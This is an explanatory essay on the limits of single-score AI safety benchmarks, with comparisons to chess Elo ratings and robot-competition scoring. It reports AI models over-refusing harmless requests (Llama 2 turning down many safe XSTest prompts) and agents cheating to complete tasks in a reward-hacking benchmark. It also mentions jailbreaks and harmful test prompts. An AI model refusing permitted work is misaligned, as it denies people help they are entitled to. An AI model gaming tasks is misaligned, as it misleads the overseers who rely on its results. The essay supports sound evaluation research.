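# Single-score benchmarks and multi-criteria evaluation for measuring AI safety

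## What does a safety benchmark score tell us?

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and much of the evidence about how well it is working comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's responses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI developers use benchmarks to compare models, track progress and find weaknesses. The EU's AI Act also refers to benchmarks in several provisions, so it matters what one can conclude from a score.

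### A test of 100 prompts

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 100 short English prompts, called *items*, that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) should refuse in almost any application. There are twenty prompts on each of five topics: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. One requests a phishing email that works. The researchers gave all 100 prompts to 15 models, and three trained annotators labelled every response as safe or unsafe. All three agreed in 92% of cases, and the researchers used the majority label for the rest.

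The rule for turning responses into numbers is the *metric*, and this one is about as simple as a metric can be. A safe response to item i counts as xᵢ = 1, an unsafe one as xᵢ = 0, and the score is

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀) / 100

S is an *aggregate score*, a single number computed from many item results. It is close to the share of prompts that the model refused, but not equal to it, because the annotators also passed responses that explained the danger or offered the user support.

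Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 (13B) scored 100%, GPT-4 scored 99%, Mistral (7B) 51% and Dolly v2 31%. Vidgen and colleagues reported the percentage of unsafe responses, so these scores are 100 minus their figures. The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. StableLM and Vicuna had similar totals, 77% and 76%, but failed on different kinds of prompts. StableLM gave no unsafe responses on physical harm and failed 45% of the prompts on illegal items, while Vicuna failed 30% and 20% respectively. The score also depends on the set-up. When the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts) telling the model to be careful, Wizard-Mega's unsafe share fell from 50% to 15%.

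A model can get a perfect score and still fail on some blatantly harmful requests. Suppose the 100 prompts were a random draw from all such requests. A model that fails on 3% of them would still pass all 100 prompts about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Each harm area has only 20 prompts, so a model that fails on 14% of requests in one area would pass all 20 about as often. The prompts were not in fact a random draw, because the researchers wrote them by hand and made them deliberately extreme. Vidgen and colleagues themselves say that having no unsafe responses means only that the test found no risks, and does not guarantee that none exist.

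Too few benchmarks report how uncertain their results are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but only 16% of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### From the score to the thing measured

People run such a test to learn about a general attribute of the model, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than about those particular 100 prompts. The attribute that a test is meant to measure is its *construct*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct.

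Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A score of 99% on the 100 prompts is decent evidence that a model seldom complies with blunt harmful requests in English. It is weak evidence that the model would refuse disguised requests, and weaker still that the model is "safe". A standard way to check such claims is to compare scores across tests. Scores on tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

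A high score can also partly reflect filtering outside the model. On *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, GPT-5 had a higher rate of non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. *UniSAFE* counts a result as a refusal even when the surrounding system blocked the request and returned an error message or nothing. A company deciding whether to sell the product may not care what blocked the request, but this matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the model would behave without the filter.

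Refusal is also only one of the behaviours that people file under safety. Safety benchmarks commonly test four:

- refusing harmful requests, as in the 100 prompts;
- answering harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous;
- truthfulness, for which CeSIA's *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions on health, law, finance and politics that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods;
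- safe conduct by agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

Some safety tests for agents contain no harmful requests. AgentHarm measures how often agents go along with malicious tasks, but the reward-hacking benchmark on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete the task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the models with reports from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A refusal score doesn't measure how often a model cheats, because these tasks contain no harmful request to refuse. Developers' own reports have also broadened to cover different kinds of behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate chapters on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its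 safeguards), hallucinations and whether the models obey restrictions, among many others.

### The model that refuses everything

A model that replies to every prompt with only an apology would score 100% on the 100 harmful prompts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe such a model as perfectly harmless but completely useless, and their benchmark, *XSTest*, would expose it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

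With two results in hand, the obvious next step is to average them:

| Imaginary model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 50% score accurately describes only the model that refuses at random, which is right about half the time on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that refuses everything also averages 50%, but it is right on every harmful prompt and wrong on every harmless one. A model that refuses nothing gets the same score with the opposite results.

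Real models don't sit in the corners of that table, but some have come fairly close. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 (70B), with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It turned down 24 of 25 questions that used violent words in an innocent setting, such as a video game. Without the system prompt, full refusals dropped to 14%. A smaller version of Llama 2, also without a system prompt, is one of the two models with a perfect score on the 100 harmful prompts. The two versions differ in size, so these results don't describe a single model, but they should make readers cautious about a perfect refusal score reported without a figure for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

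*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national-security and public-safety risks, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version and scores models from 0 to 100 on risk and over-refusal, where lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1 was between them on both, at 21.69 and 5.2. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, ranks models by risk score and gives over-refusal in brackets, so a model that refused every prompt would rank first despite an over-refusal score of 100.

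One of the two results can also improve from one release to the next while the other gets worse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on cyber-related test cases for its programming tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. If that is right, any weighted average of the two rates is higher for Astra than for Sol. For Sonnet 5 on those test cases, the average can rise or fall depending on how much weight wrongly refused requests get relative to wrongly answered ones.

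### Ranking systems and tracking a field

People use benchmark scores for two different purposes. One is to rank the systems available today, for example when a company is choosing which model to build into its product. The other is to track a field over years, for example to see whether the systems of 2026 behave more safely than those of 2023, and by how much.

To rank systems, a benchmark must give them the same items under the same conditions, their scores must differ, and the differences must be larger than chance would produce. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 differed by a single response on the 100 prompts, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other. A ranking requires little else, so it doesn't matter whether a score of 80% means anything in absolute terms or whether the test will still be useful in two years.

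To track a field over time, a benchmark has to keep measuring the same construct and leave room for higher scores, and testers need a way to connect new scores with old ones when they replace the items. It also helps if a point means roughly the same anywhere on the scale, which is not true of percentages near 100. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated its policies, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The score rose by only about 1.5 points, but failures fell by more than half, from about 27 per thousand requests to about 12.

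Safety benchmarks have trouble with most of these demands. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, an online record of 81 models' responses to all 450 prompts, now lists the test as *saturated*, meaning that nearly every current model passes it and it no longer separates them. Testers can respond by changing the test, but then new scores can't be compared with old ones. According to *Section 8*, a page of third-party notes on an Anthropic safety report, Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84% on violating requests, compared with 98.76% for Opus 4.1 in 2025. But Anthropic had since added a category on illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time, so the two scores aren't comparable. Mythos Preview can still be ranked against Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.27% overall with the new category included.

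CeSIA describes a similar succession of tests in computer vision, from handwritten digits in 1998 to small colour photographs in 2009, and then to 1.2 million images in a thousand categories. Each new benchmark gave researchers something harder to work on, but the scores are not on one scale, so 95% on digits cannot be directly compared with 95% on photographs. For safety, keeping any series of benchmarks going is a further problem. Stanford HAI (2026), in its yearly AI Index report, finds that responsible-AI benchmarking is increasing but not keeping up with AI advances and deployments.

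### Which harms count

On the 100 prompts, GPT-4 and Falcon (40B) both scored 99%. GPT-4's one unsafe response was about scams and fraud, and Falcon's was about child abuse. The scoring rule counts these failures equally, though many people would not. Giving every item the same weight is a judgment about how much each failure matters, as is the decision to write twenty prompts for each area.

Tests of chess or arithmetic involve choices too, but people agree on what counts as winning a game or getting a sum right, whereas they disagree about what counts as harm. Bean and colleagues cite "harmlessness" as an example of a construct with contested definitions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, calls such benchmarks normative rather than descriptive.

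One way to limit the disagreement is to test only what almost everyone condemns, as Vidgen and colleagues did in 2023. Artificial Analysis made the same choice for its Safety Index, a composite score launched on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) restricts the index, for now, to harms that are "near universally condemned", and leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response there is a matter of judgement. This is a sensible place to start, but the more widely people agree on the harms in a test, the less of safety the test is likely to cover. Companies also still have to judge how to trade harms against usefulness. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than helpful answers in its formula because it considers the harms so grave. Anthropic made a comparable choice in September 2026 when it let the filters around Claude Fable 5.1 go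 on blocking some harmless cybersecurity work to keep a wider safety margin. Both decisions are defensible, but a different company could reasonably have chosen another balance, and its scores would have been different.

In computer chess, a single rating was enough to rank programs and track the field's progress. Can one score measure progress in AI safety in the same way? If not, how should researchers and developers report safety results?

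## Why could one rating track progress in computer chess?

A chess program's rating comes from games against other players, not from a fixed set of items like the 100 prompts. The rating is useful because it predicts the results of future games.

The usual scale is the *Elo rating*, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is

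E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1800 and B is rated 1600. The exponent is (1600 − 1800)/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316 ≈ 0.76. Over 100 games, A should score about 76 points, from any mix of wins and draws. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a program rated 3400 should do as well against one rated 3200.

After each game the ratings move towards the result:

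new Ra = Ra + K × (S − E)

Here S is the score A actually got, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K = 20, A gains 4.8 points for beating B, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. If A averages 0.76 against B, these gains and losses cancel out over many games. If A does better, its rating climbs until the gap matches the results.

### The rating record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since 1984. Its members play the programs against one another on standard hardware, at the slow pace of serious tournaments. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) gives the pace as 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves an hour, and the newest test machine as a desktop computer with an eight-core processor. In the early years, volunteers tested the programs at home, usually in 20-game matches, and the association refused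 results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. By May 2023, the list was based on 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

The association calculated a program's rating from its opponents' average rating and the share of points it scored against them. By the formula above, a program that scores 64% against opponents averaging 2400 has a rating of about 2500. Results between programs only fix the differences between their ratings, so the association also arranged several hundred games against human tournament players to tie the scale to human ratings. Old games stayed in the calculation, and chains of common opponents linked programs that had never met. Ratings therefore stayed comparable even as new opponents constantly arrived and made the test harder, which avoided the loss of comparability that safety benchmarks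 have when testers replace their items.

The list also gave margins of error. In 1989 the chess computer Mephisto Polgar had a rating of 2057, give or take 57, after 94 games. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973, below the original range. The association used 95% intervals, so it expected about one range in twenty to be wrong, and it warned readers not to attach significance to differences of 10 or 20 points.

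AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program on the list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Assuming a straight-line trend, it found no sudden jumps worth ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump it reports, in 2008, was worth about four years. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them, but other accounts also describe a steady climb.

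One of those accounts led to an accurate forecast. *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's from about 1993, drew one line through the best programs' ratings, which were rising by 40 points a year, and another through the best humans' ratings, which were rising by about two. The lines crossed in 1997, at a rating of about 2820. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The forecast was much closer than that of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that it would take ten years.

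This was partly luck. The Dr. Dobb's article gave 1994 as a likelier date, because IBM was already building a much faster machine. Nobody could check the predicted rating either, because Deep Blue played only six games in the match, too few to earn a rating (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). Still, the straight line gave a more accurate date than inside knowledge of the hardware did.

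### What a rating point is worth

*Singularity Skepticism 3*, a January 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP by the computer scientist Ed Felten, defends his argument that exponential improvement in what goes into an AI system can produce much slower improvement in what it does. He had drawn this argument from the near-straight line of computer chess ratings, which rose by 40 or 50 points a year while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially.

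Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. This is easy to make precise. Replace each rating R with q = 10^(R/400), and the expected score becomes

E = qa / (qa + qb)

This gives the same prediction for every game, but a gain of 50 Elo points a year now multiplies q by 10^0.125, which is growth of about 33% a year. Felten calls this kind of scale "ExpElo" and accepts that it is mathematically just as good. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate about AI progress, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced, 200 Elo points apart.

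That is a good reason to think Elo is the scale chess players find natural, but a weaker reason to think that equal steps in rating are equal steps in quality. The steps from 1400 to 1600 and from 3400 to 3600 are equal only in that the stronger player should score 0.76 against the weaker. This is enough to tell which program is stronger, or whether this year's programs beat last year's. But a chart of ratings can't show whether machine intelligence is growing linearly or exponentially, because the shape of the curve depends on the choice of units.

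Felten also expected the line to flatten soon, on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In games of fifty moves a side, a player who makes one mistake in every hundred moves would play half its games without a mistake and split the points in those games with a perfect opponent. Even if it lost all the others, it would score 25%, which would put it at most about 200 points below perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600, and he thought AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, might already be at 3500.

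The first program rated above 3600 on the Swedish list was Lc0, which entered at 3610 in May 2023 after 297 games. This doesn't refute Regan's estimate, since ratings from different groups of players aren't on quite the same scale. The top rating seems to have been rising more slowly by then, though. The leader in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) was rated 3578, so the record had risen 32 points in about 16 months, roughly half Felten's rate of 50 a year. Two ratings with wide margins of error are weak evidence, but they fit what he predicted.

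### Better programs or faster computers?

Each entry on the Swedish list is a program running on a particular computer, so its rating reflects both, much as a safety score can reflect both a model and the filters around it. Up to 1995, the association found that doubling a computer's speed added about 70 points. If speeds doubled every two years, faster hardware alone would have added about 35 points a year, which is most of the trend.

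The 2008 jump shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of hardware and software afterwards. The association moved some programs to a faster machine with more memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Katja Grace, in an analysis quoted by AI Impacts, compared the Swedish list with two others whose testers had not changed their hardware. Those lists also jumped when Rybka arrived, but by roughly 120 points less, which is about as much as the average program on the Swedish list gained at that time. So new hardware and better software each produced a large part of the jump.

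The effects of hardware and software are much easier to separate when testers hold one fixed. The May 2023 list rates the program Arasan 23.4 at 3524 on the association's newer machine and 3439 on an older one, so the newer machine added about 85 points. On the older machine, Arasan 23.4 was 202 points ahead of version 21.2, and that gain came from software. Similarly, a version of the program Komodo that judged positions with a neural network was more than 100 points stronger than the best version without one. All these figures have margins of error. The comparisons were possible only because the association recorded which machine each program ran on, which the rating alone would not have shown.

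### Why one number was enough

Chess suits a single rating partly because its rules define success. Checkmate wins regardless of playing style, and every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, so testers never had to debate what a good result was or how much weight to give it. That was rare in AI research. In a 1991 panel discussion published in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International contrasted chess with natural-language understanding, where it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis improved on earlier work. Dr. Dobb's made the same complaint about robotics and common-sense reasoning, and robot competitions have had to find other ways of scoring.

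The rating scale also has no fixed maximum. A chess program that beats every current rival can still gain points when a stronger rival appears, whereas a program that passes 100 prompts out of 100 cannot score higher. Perfect play does limit how high ratings can go, as Felten says, but for decades programs were too far below that limit for it to matter.

A rating still applies only to the conditions in which the games were played. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, announces new figures from another group of testers, with separate lists for slow games, fast games and chess variants. A program that plays very well with fifteen minutes on the clock may play less well with two, so even chess programmers use more than one number when the conditions differ.

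The remaining condition is that strength must be nearly *transitive*, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Elo's formula assumes transitivity because it gives each player one position on a line and predicts every result from the distance between the two players' positions.

### Programs that beat one another in a circle

Suppose three programs play equally many games against each other. A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 76% against A:

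| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 76% | 24% | 50% | 2000 |
| B | 24% | – | 76% | 50% | 2000 |
| C | 76% | 24% | – | 50% | 2000 |

All three average 50%, so they get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even score in every match. Each prediction is wrong by 26 percentage points. Playing more games wouldn't help, because the errors come from putting all three on a single scale, not from noise in the results.

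The ratings also depend on which programs take part. If an exact copy of B joins the group, A has two opponents it usually beats, while C has two that usually beat it. If every pair again plays equally many games, the best-fitting ratings put A about 46 points above B and C about 46 points below B. A is then rated more than 90 points above C, although no program has changed and C still scores 76% against A.

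*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses both problems and proposes an extended Elo rating, which gives each player extra numbers to describe circular patterns of this kind, and a way of averaging results that isn't affected by adding copies. The extended rating predicts results better, but it is no longer one number.

Computer chess had a mild form of the problem. Some programmers tuned their "killer libraries", stores of prepared opening moves, to beat particular rivals. A program could then win a match against one of those rivals without being any stronger against other opponents. The Swedish association disliked the practice but felt unable to disqualify the results. Instead, it tested each program against as many different opponents as possible, including old ones that programmers were unlikely to have prepared for. This works if the circular effects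 are small compared with general differences in strength. In chess they evidently were, since the ratings predicted results so well.

### What the rating left out

The AI researchers who took up chess hoped to learn about intelligence as well as build strong chess programs. In the 1960s, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod reportedly called chess the *drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, imagines a critic telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to work on elephants instead, since they are far more useful. Morgan could have replied that a new generation of flies takes two weeks and that thousands of them fit in a bottle.

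Ensmenger, a historian of computing, thinks the choice of chess steered AI research in ways nobody planned. Ratings and tournaments gave computer chess a public record of steady improvement, which most of AI lacked. They also favoured one method, *minimax* search. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each position at that depth, for example by counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its own best move.

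The mathematician Claude Shannon described the minimax method in 1950 and expected it to play slowly and badly. He preferred programs that would examine only a few promising moves, as people do. But minimax was simple to write, and it played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger judges that computer chess then produced little fundamental theory.

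John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had made a similar complaint just after Deep Blue's victory. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) compares computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". McCarthy names three habits of human players that tournament programs had given up or never acquired. People ignore most moves, dismiss a move if something similar has just failed elsewhere, and split the board into regions they think about separately. He argues that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well as before, while the programs of 1997 couldn't have searched deeply at all.

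A rating reflects none of this, nor the amount of computing a program uses, which McCarthy puts at many millions of times what a human player needs. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) suggested competitions in which programs face the same difficult positions and the winner is the one that finds the answers after examining the fewest positions. In 1997 he proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines. These contests would still have produced a score, but programmers couldn't have raised it by buying faster hardware.

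The 1991 panel had already argued about this while Deep Blue was still being built. Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on game-playing programs, said that most computer chess had become engineering. He said that making a program's move generator 10% faster helped at the next tournament, while teaching the program to learn did not. He also believed that the usual methods would fall short of the world champion for a long time, but was proved wrong within six years. His colleague Tony Marsland defended the contests, saying that twenty years of championships had clearly shown which methods worked and that other areas of AI would benefit from similar testing.

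Wilkins replied to the critics that chess had produced general methods. He listed ways of building databases by working through every possible position, and several search techniques, including *iterative deepening*, in which a program searches to a shallow depth and then repeatedly goes deeper. Schaeffer agreed that iterative deepening was useful outside chess. But Wilkins also thought that faster hardware had made chess a poorer place to look for new ideas. He suggested tournaments in which programs learn the rules of the game only when the match starts, so that nobody can tune them in advance.

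Kasparov later argued in *Science* that AlphaZero had kept chess useful for studying thought. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. His argument is a fair answer to the claim that chess has nothing left to teach, but a weaker defence of the decades of tournament chess, because AlphaZero grew out of DeepMind's work on Go, where brute-force search had failed.

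The critics have a good case about the research, but for decades the rating accurately measured what it was meant to measure, the ability to win chess games. Problems arose when people treated it as a measure of progress towards intelligence, or used it to decide which research was worth doing.

### Ratings from human votes

Developers of language models have borrowed the chess scale. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that later became LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Chatbot Arena*. The site fits ratings to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same expected-score formula as Elo. A model rated 100 points above another should therefore win about 64% of the votes between them, with each tie counted as half a win.

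The calculation is the same as in chess, but a visitor's preference decides the winner rather than a fixed rule. The visitor may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is longer, friendlier or better laid out. The site's operators have responded by publishing ratings that adjust for length and formatting.

Disagreement among voters can also produce circles, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with two thirds of the votes. All three get the same rating, which hides the voters' different preferences. Chess doesn't have this problem because the result of a game doesn't depend on spectators' preferences.

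Developers can also influence which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high by luck alone. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, compared with about 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. A company with more of the data can learn more about what voters like.

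LMArena disputed the study's account, replying that its policy on testing before release was public, that any developer could submit several versions, and that published models keep receiving new votes. New votes are a good remedy for luck because they will pull an inflated rating back down, but they don't address the case where voters prefer a version for its style. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the site, while the downloadable version ranked far lower.

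A more basic difficulty for safety is that visitors who ask for something harmful have little reason to vote for a model that refuses, so a model's rating could fall because the model had become safer.

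## How do robot competitions judge many abilities at once?

A household robot has to find its way around, recognise people, understand speech and pick things up. No rule determines which robot is best overall the way checkmate determines who wins a chess game, so competition organisers have to decide what earns points and how many.

RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for household robots, began in 2006. The robots work without remote control in a furnished apartment that the teams see only when they arrive, and some tests take place in a real restaurant or shop. In a test called Cocktail Party, five strangers sit or stand in a room. Three of them wave the robot over, one after another, and order drinks, which the robot has to fetch from the kitchen.

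*RoboCup@Home*, by Iocchi, Holz and colleagues, analyses seven years of competition results. It lists nine abilities, or *functionalities*: navigation, mapping, recognising people, tracking people, recognising objects, handling objects, speech recognition, gesture recognition and "cognition", meaning working out what the user needs and how to provide it. Each test requires several of these abilities.

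### From all-or-nothing scores to phases

In 2006 and 2007, a robot got points for a test only if it completed the whole test. A robot that took an order, found the kitchen and then dropped the drink would score zero, the same as a robot that never moved. If its team returned a year later with a robot that failed only at the final handover, that robot would still score zero. The organisers also couldn't tell from a zero which ability had failed.

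In *On RoboCup@Home*, Holz, Ruiz del Solar and colleagues mention two further obstacles to measuring progress. The tests changed every year, and teams faced different conditions because the 2007 tests had a first round in which teams could bring their own objects, markers and helpers. The organisers dropped that round but kept changing the tests, since teams can tune a robot to a fixed test without making it any better at housework.

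From 2008, the organisers split each standard test into phases. A robot must complete a phase to earn the points for it and start the next one. Its score for the test is the sum of those points.

A simple case shows what this changed. Suppose a test has four phases worth equal points, and a robot completes half the phases it starts. Its team then has time to perfect either the first phase or the last:

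| Imaginary robot | Completes the whole test | Average share of phase points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% reliable in every phase | 6% | 23% |
| Perfect in the first phase, 50% in the others | 12.5% | 47% |
| Perfect in the last phase, 50% in the others | 12.5% | 25% |

Phase scoring gives a weak robot partial credit, but it rewards early phases much more than late ones. Perfecting the first phase doubles the robot's average score here, while perfecting the last barely changes it. Iocchi and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the phases affects the total, but they also see an advantage in it. They wanted teams to build robots that are average at everything, and such a robot will generally outscore one with one superb ability and several poor ones, which soon gets stuck.

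### Crediting points to abilities

A test score still doesn't show how good robots are at navigation or speech. To estimate this, the organisers gave each functionality f a weight w(f, p) in each phase p, with the weights in a phase adding up to 1. If the phase is worth M(p) points and the robot completes it, functionality f gets

S(f, p) = w(f, p) × M(p)

and otherwise it gets nothing. In the organisers' example, a phase worth 100 points requires navigation, with a weight of 0.7, and person tracking, with a weight of 0.3. A robot that completes it earns 70 points for navigation and 30 for person tracking.

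The robot's overall score for a functionality is the share of the available points that it earned:

σ(f) = sum of S(f, p) over all phases / sum of w(f, p) × M(p) over all phases

Suppose the robot then fails a second phase, worth 50 points, that requires only navigation. Its navigation score is 70/120, or 58%, and its person-tracking score is 30/30, or 100%.

When a phase fails, the method can penalise functionalities that worked. If the robot loses sight of the person in the first phase, it gets none of the 70 points for navigation, even if it drove perfectly. The organisers know that at least one functionality failed, but they can't tell which because they have no access to the robot's internal data. A low navigation score may therefore reflect poor person tracking.

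The functionality scores don't affect the ranking. Teams win prizes on their test scores, and the organisers use the functionality scores to plan the next year's rules. Under the policy Holz and colleagues describe, the organisers make a functionality harder if robots score highly on it and leave it alone if they score poorly. If teams haven't developed it at all, the organisers make it compulsory and give it more points.

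### Results from 2008 to 2014

The table gives the best score that any finalist achieved on each functionality, as a percentage of the available points:

| Functionality | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 40 | 47 | 33 | 61 | 52 | 27 | 76 |
| Mapping | 100 | 100 | 21 | 33 | 10 | 26 | 97 |
| Recognising people | 32 | 69 | 57 | 48 | 62 | 51 | 66 |
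| Tracking people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 51 | 73 |
| Recognising objects | 29 | 39 | 6 | 35 | 56 | 37 | 97 |
| Handling objects | 3 | 48 | 29 | 49 | 73 | 45 | 93 |
| Speech | 87 | 89 | 50 | 76 | 90 | 46 | 60 |
| Gestures | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 | 88 | 44 | 84 |
| Cognition | – | – | 17 | 68 | 32 | 36 | 31 |
| Average | 49 | 62 | 42 | 63 | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Spread | 41 | 35 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 21 |

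The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores in a column typically lie from their average. The figures here are calculated from the scores above them. Iocchi and colleagues print slightly different figures for 2012 and 2014, and they seem to have swapped the spreads of the best and average scores for 2010.

The spread fell from 41 points in 2008 to 9 in 2013, then rose to 21 in 2014. Iocchi and colleagues take the decline as evidence that teams were building better-balanced robots, and they credit the rule changes. The gesture scores give their explanation some support. When the organisers made gestures compulsory in 2010, the best score rose from 0% to 62%, so at least one team had given its robot a new ability.

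But the organisers also narrowed the spread by making easy tests harder. In 2010 they moved a test into a real shop, and the best mapping score fell from 100% to 21%. In 2012 they let bystanders crowd the test in which a robot follows a person, and the best tracking score fell from 100% to 62%. Changes like these bring the scores closer together even if no robot improves. In 2013, when the spread was smallest, the best scores averaged 40%, the lowest of the seven years.

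The best scores in a column can also belong to different robots, so a column of similar scores doesn't prove that any one robot was balanced. The finalists' average scores have much the same problem. Their spread fell from 27 points in 2008 to 13 in 2014, but averages can look balanced when one robot hears well and sees badly and another has the opposite strengths.

Scores that rose while the tests got harder are better evidence of progress. Until 2009 the robots had to recognise at most ten objects, all known to the teams in advance, and the best score that year was 39%. By 2014 it was 97%, although the organisers had enlarged the set and added unknown and transparent objects. The score for handling objects rose from 3% to 93%, while the task changed from picking up the only object on a table to finding the right one among several.

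It is harder to say how much progress this represents. The rules committee could judge that a new version of a test was harder than the old one, but not by how much, so nobody can convert a 2014 score into its 2009 equivalent. In chess, chains of common opponents connected old and new ratings.

### Testing one module or the whole robot

It is better to measure a single ability by testing it separately. RoCKIn, a European project that held competitions for household and factory robots in 2014 and 2015, used both separate tests and tests of the whole robot. Its *functionality benchmarks* each tested one module, meaning the hardware and software for a single ability, and its *task benchmarks* tested the complete robot on a job that usually needed several modules (Lima, Nardi and colleagues, 2016, *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League*).

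Robot competitions can test grasping with a task benchmark or a functionality benchmark. In a task benchmark, the robot drives to a table, finds an item with its camera and picks it up. If it drops the item, the grasping module may have failed, but the navigation module may also have stopped the robot in an awkward place, or the vision module may have misjudged the item's shape. In a functionality benchmark, the testers put the robot in a known position and give it precise information about the item, so the result depends almost entirely on grasping. They can also repeat the trial under nearly identical conditions.

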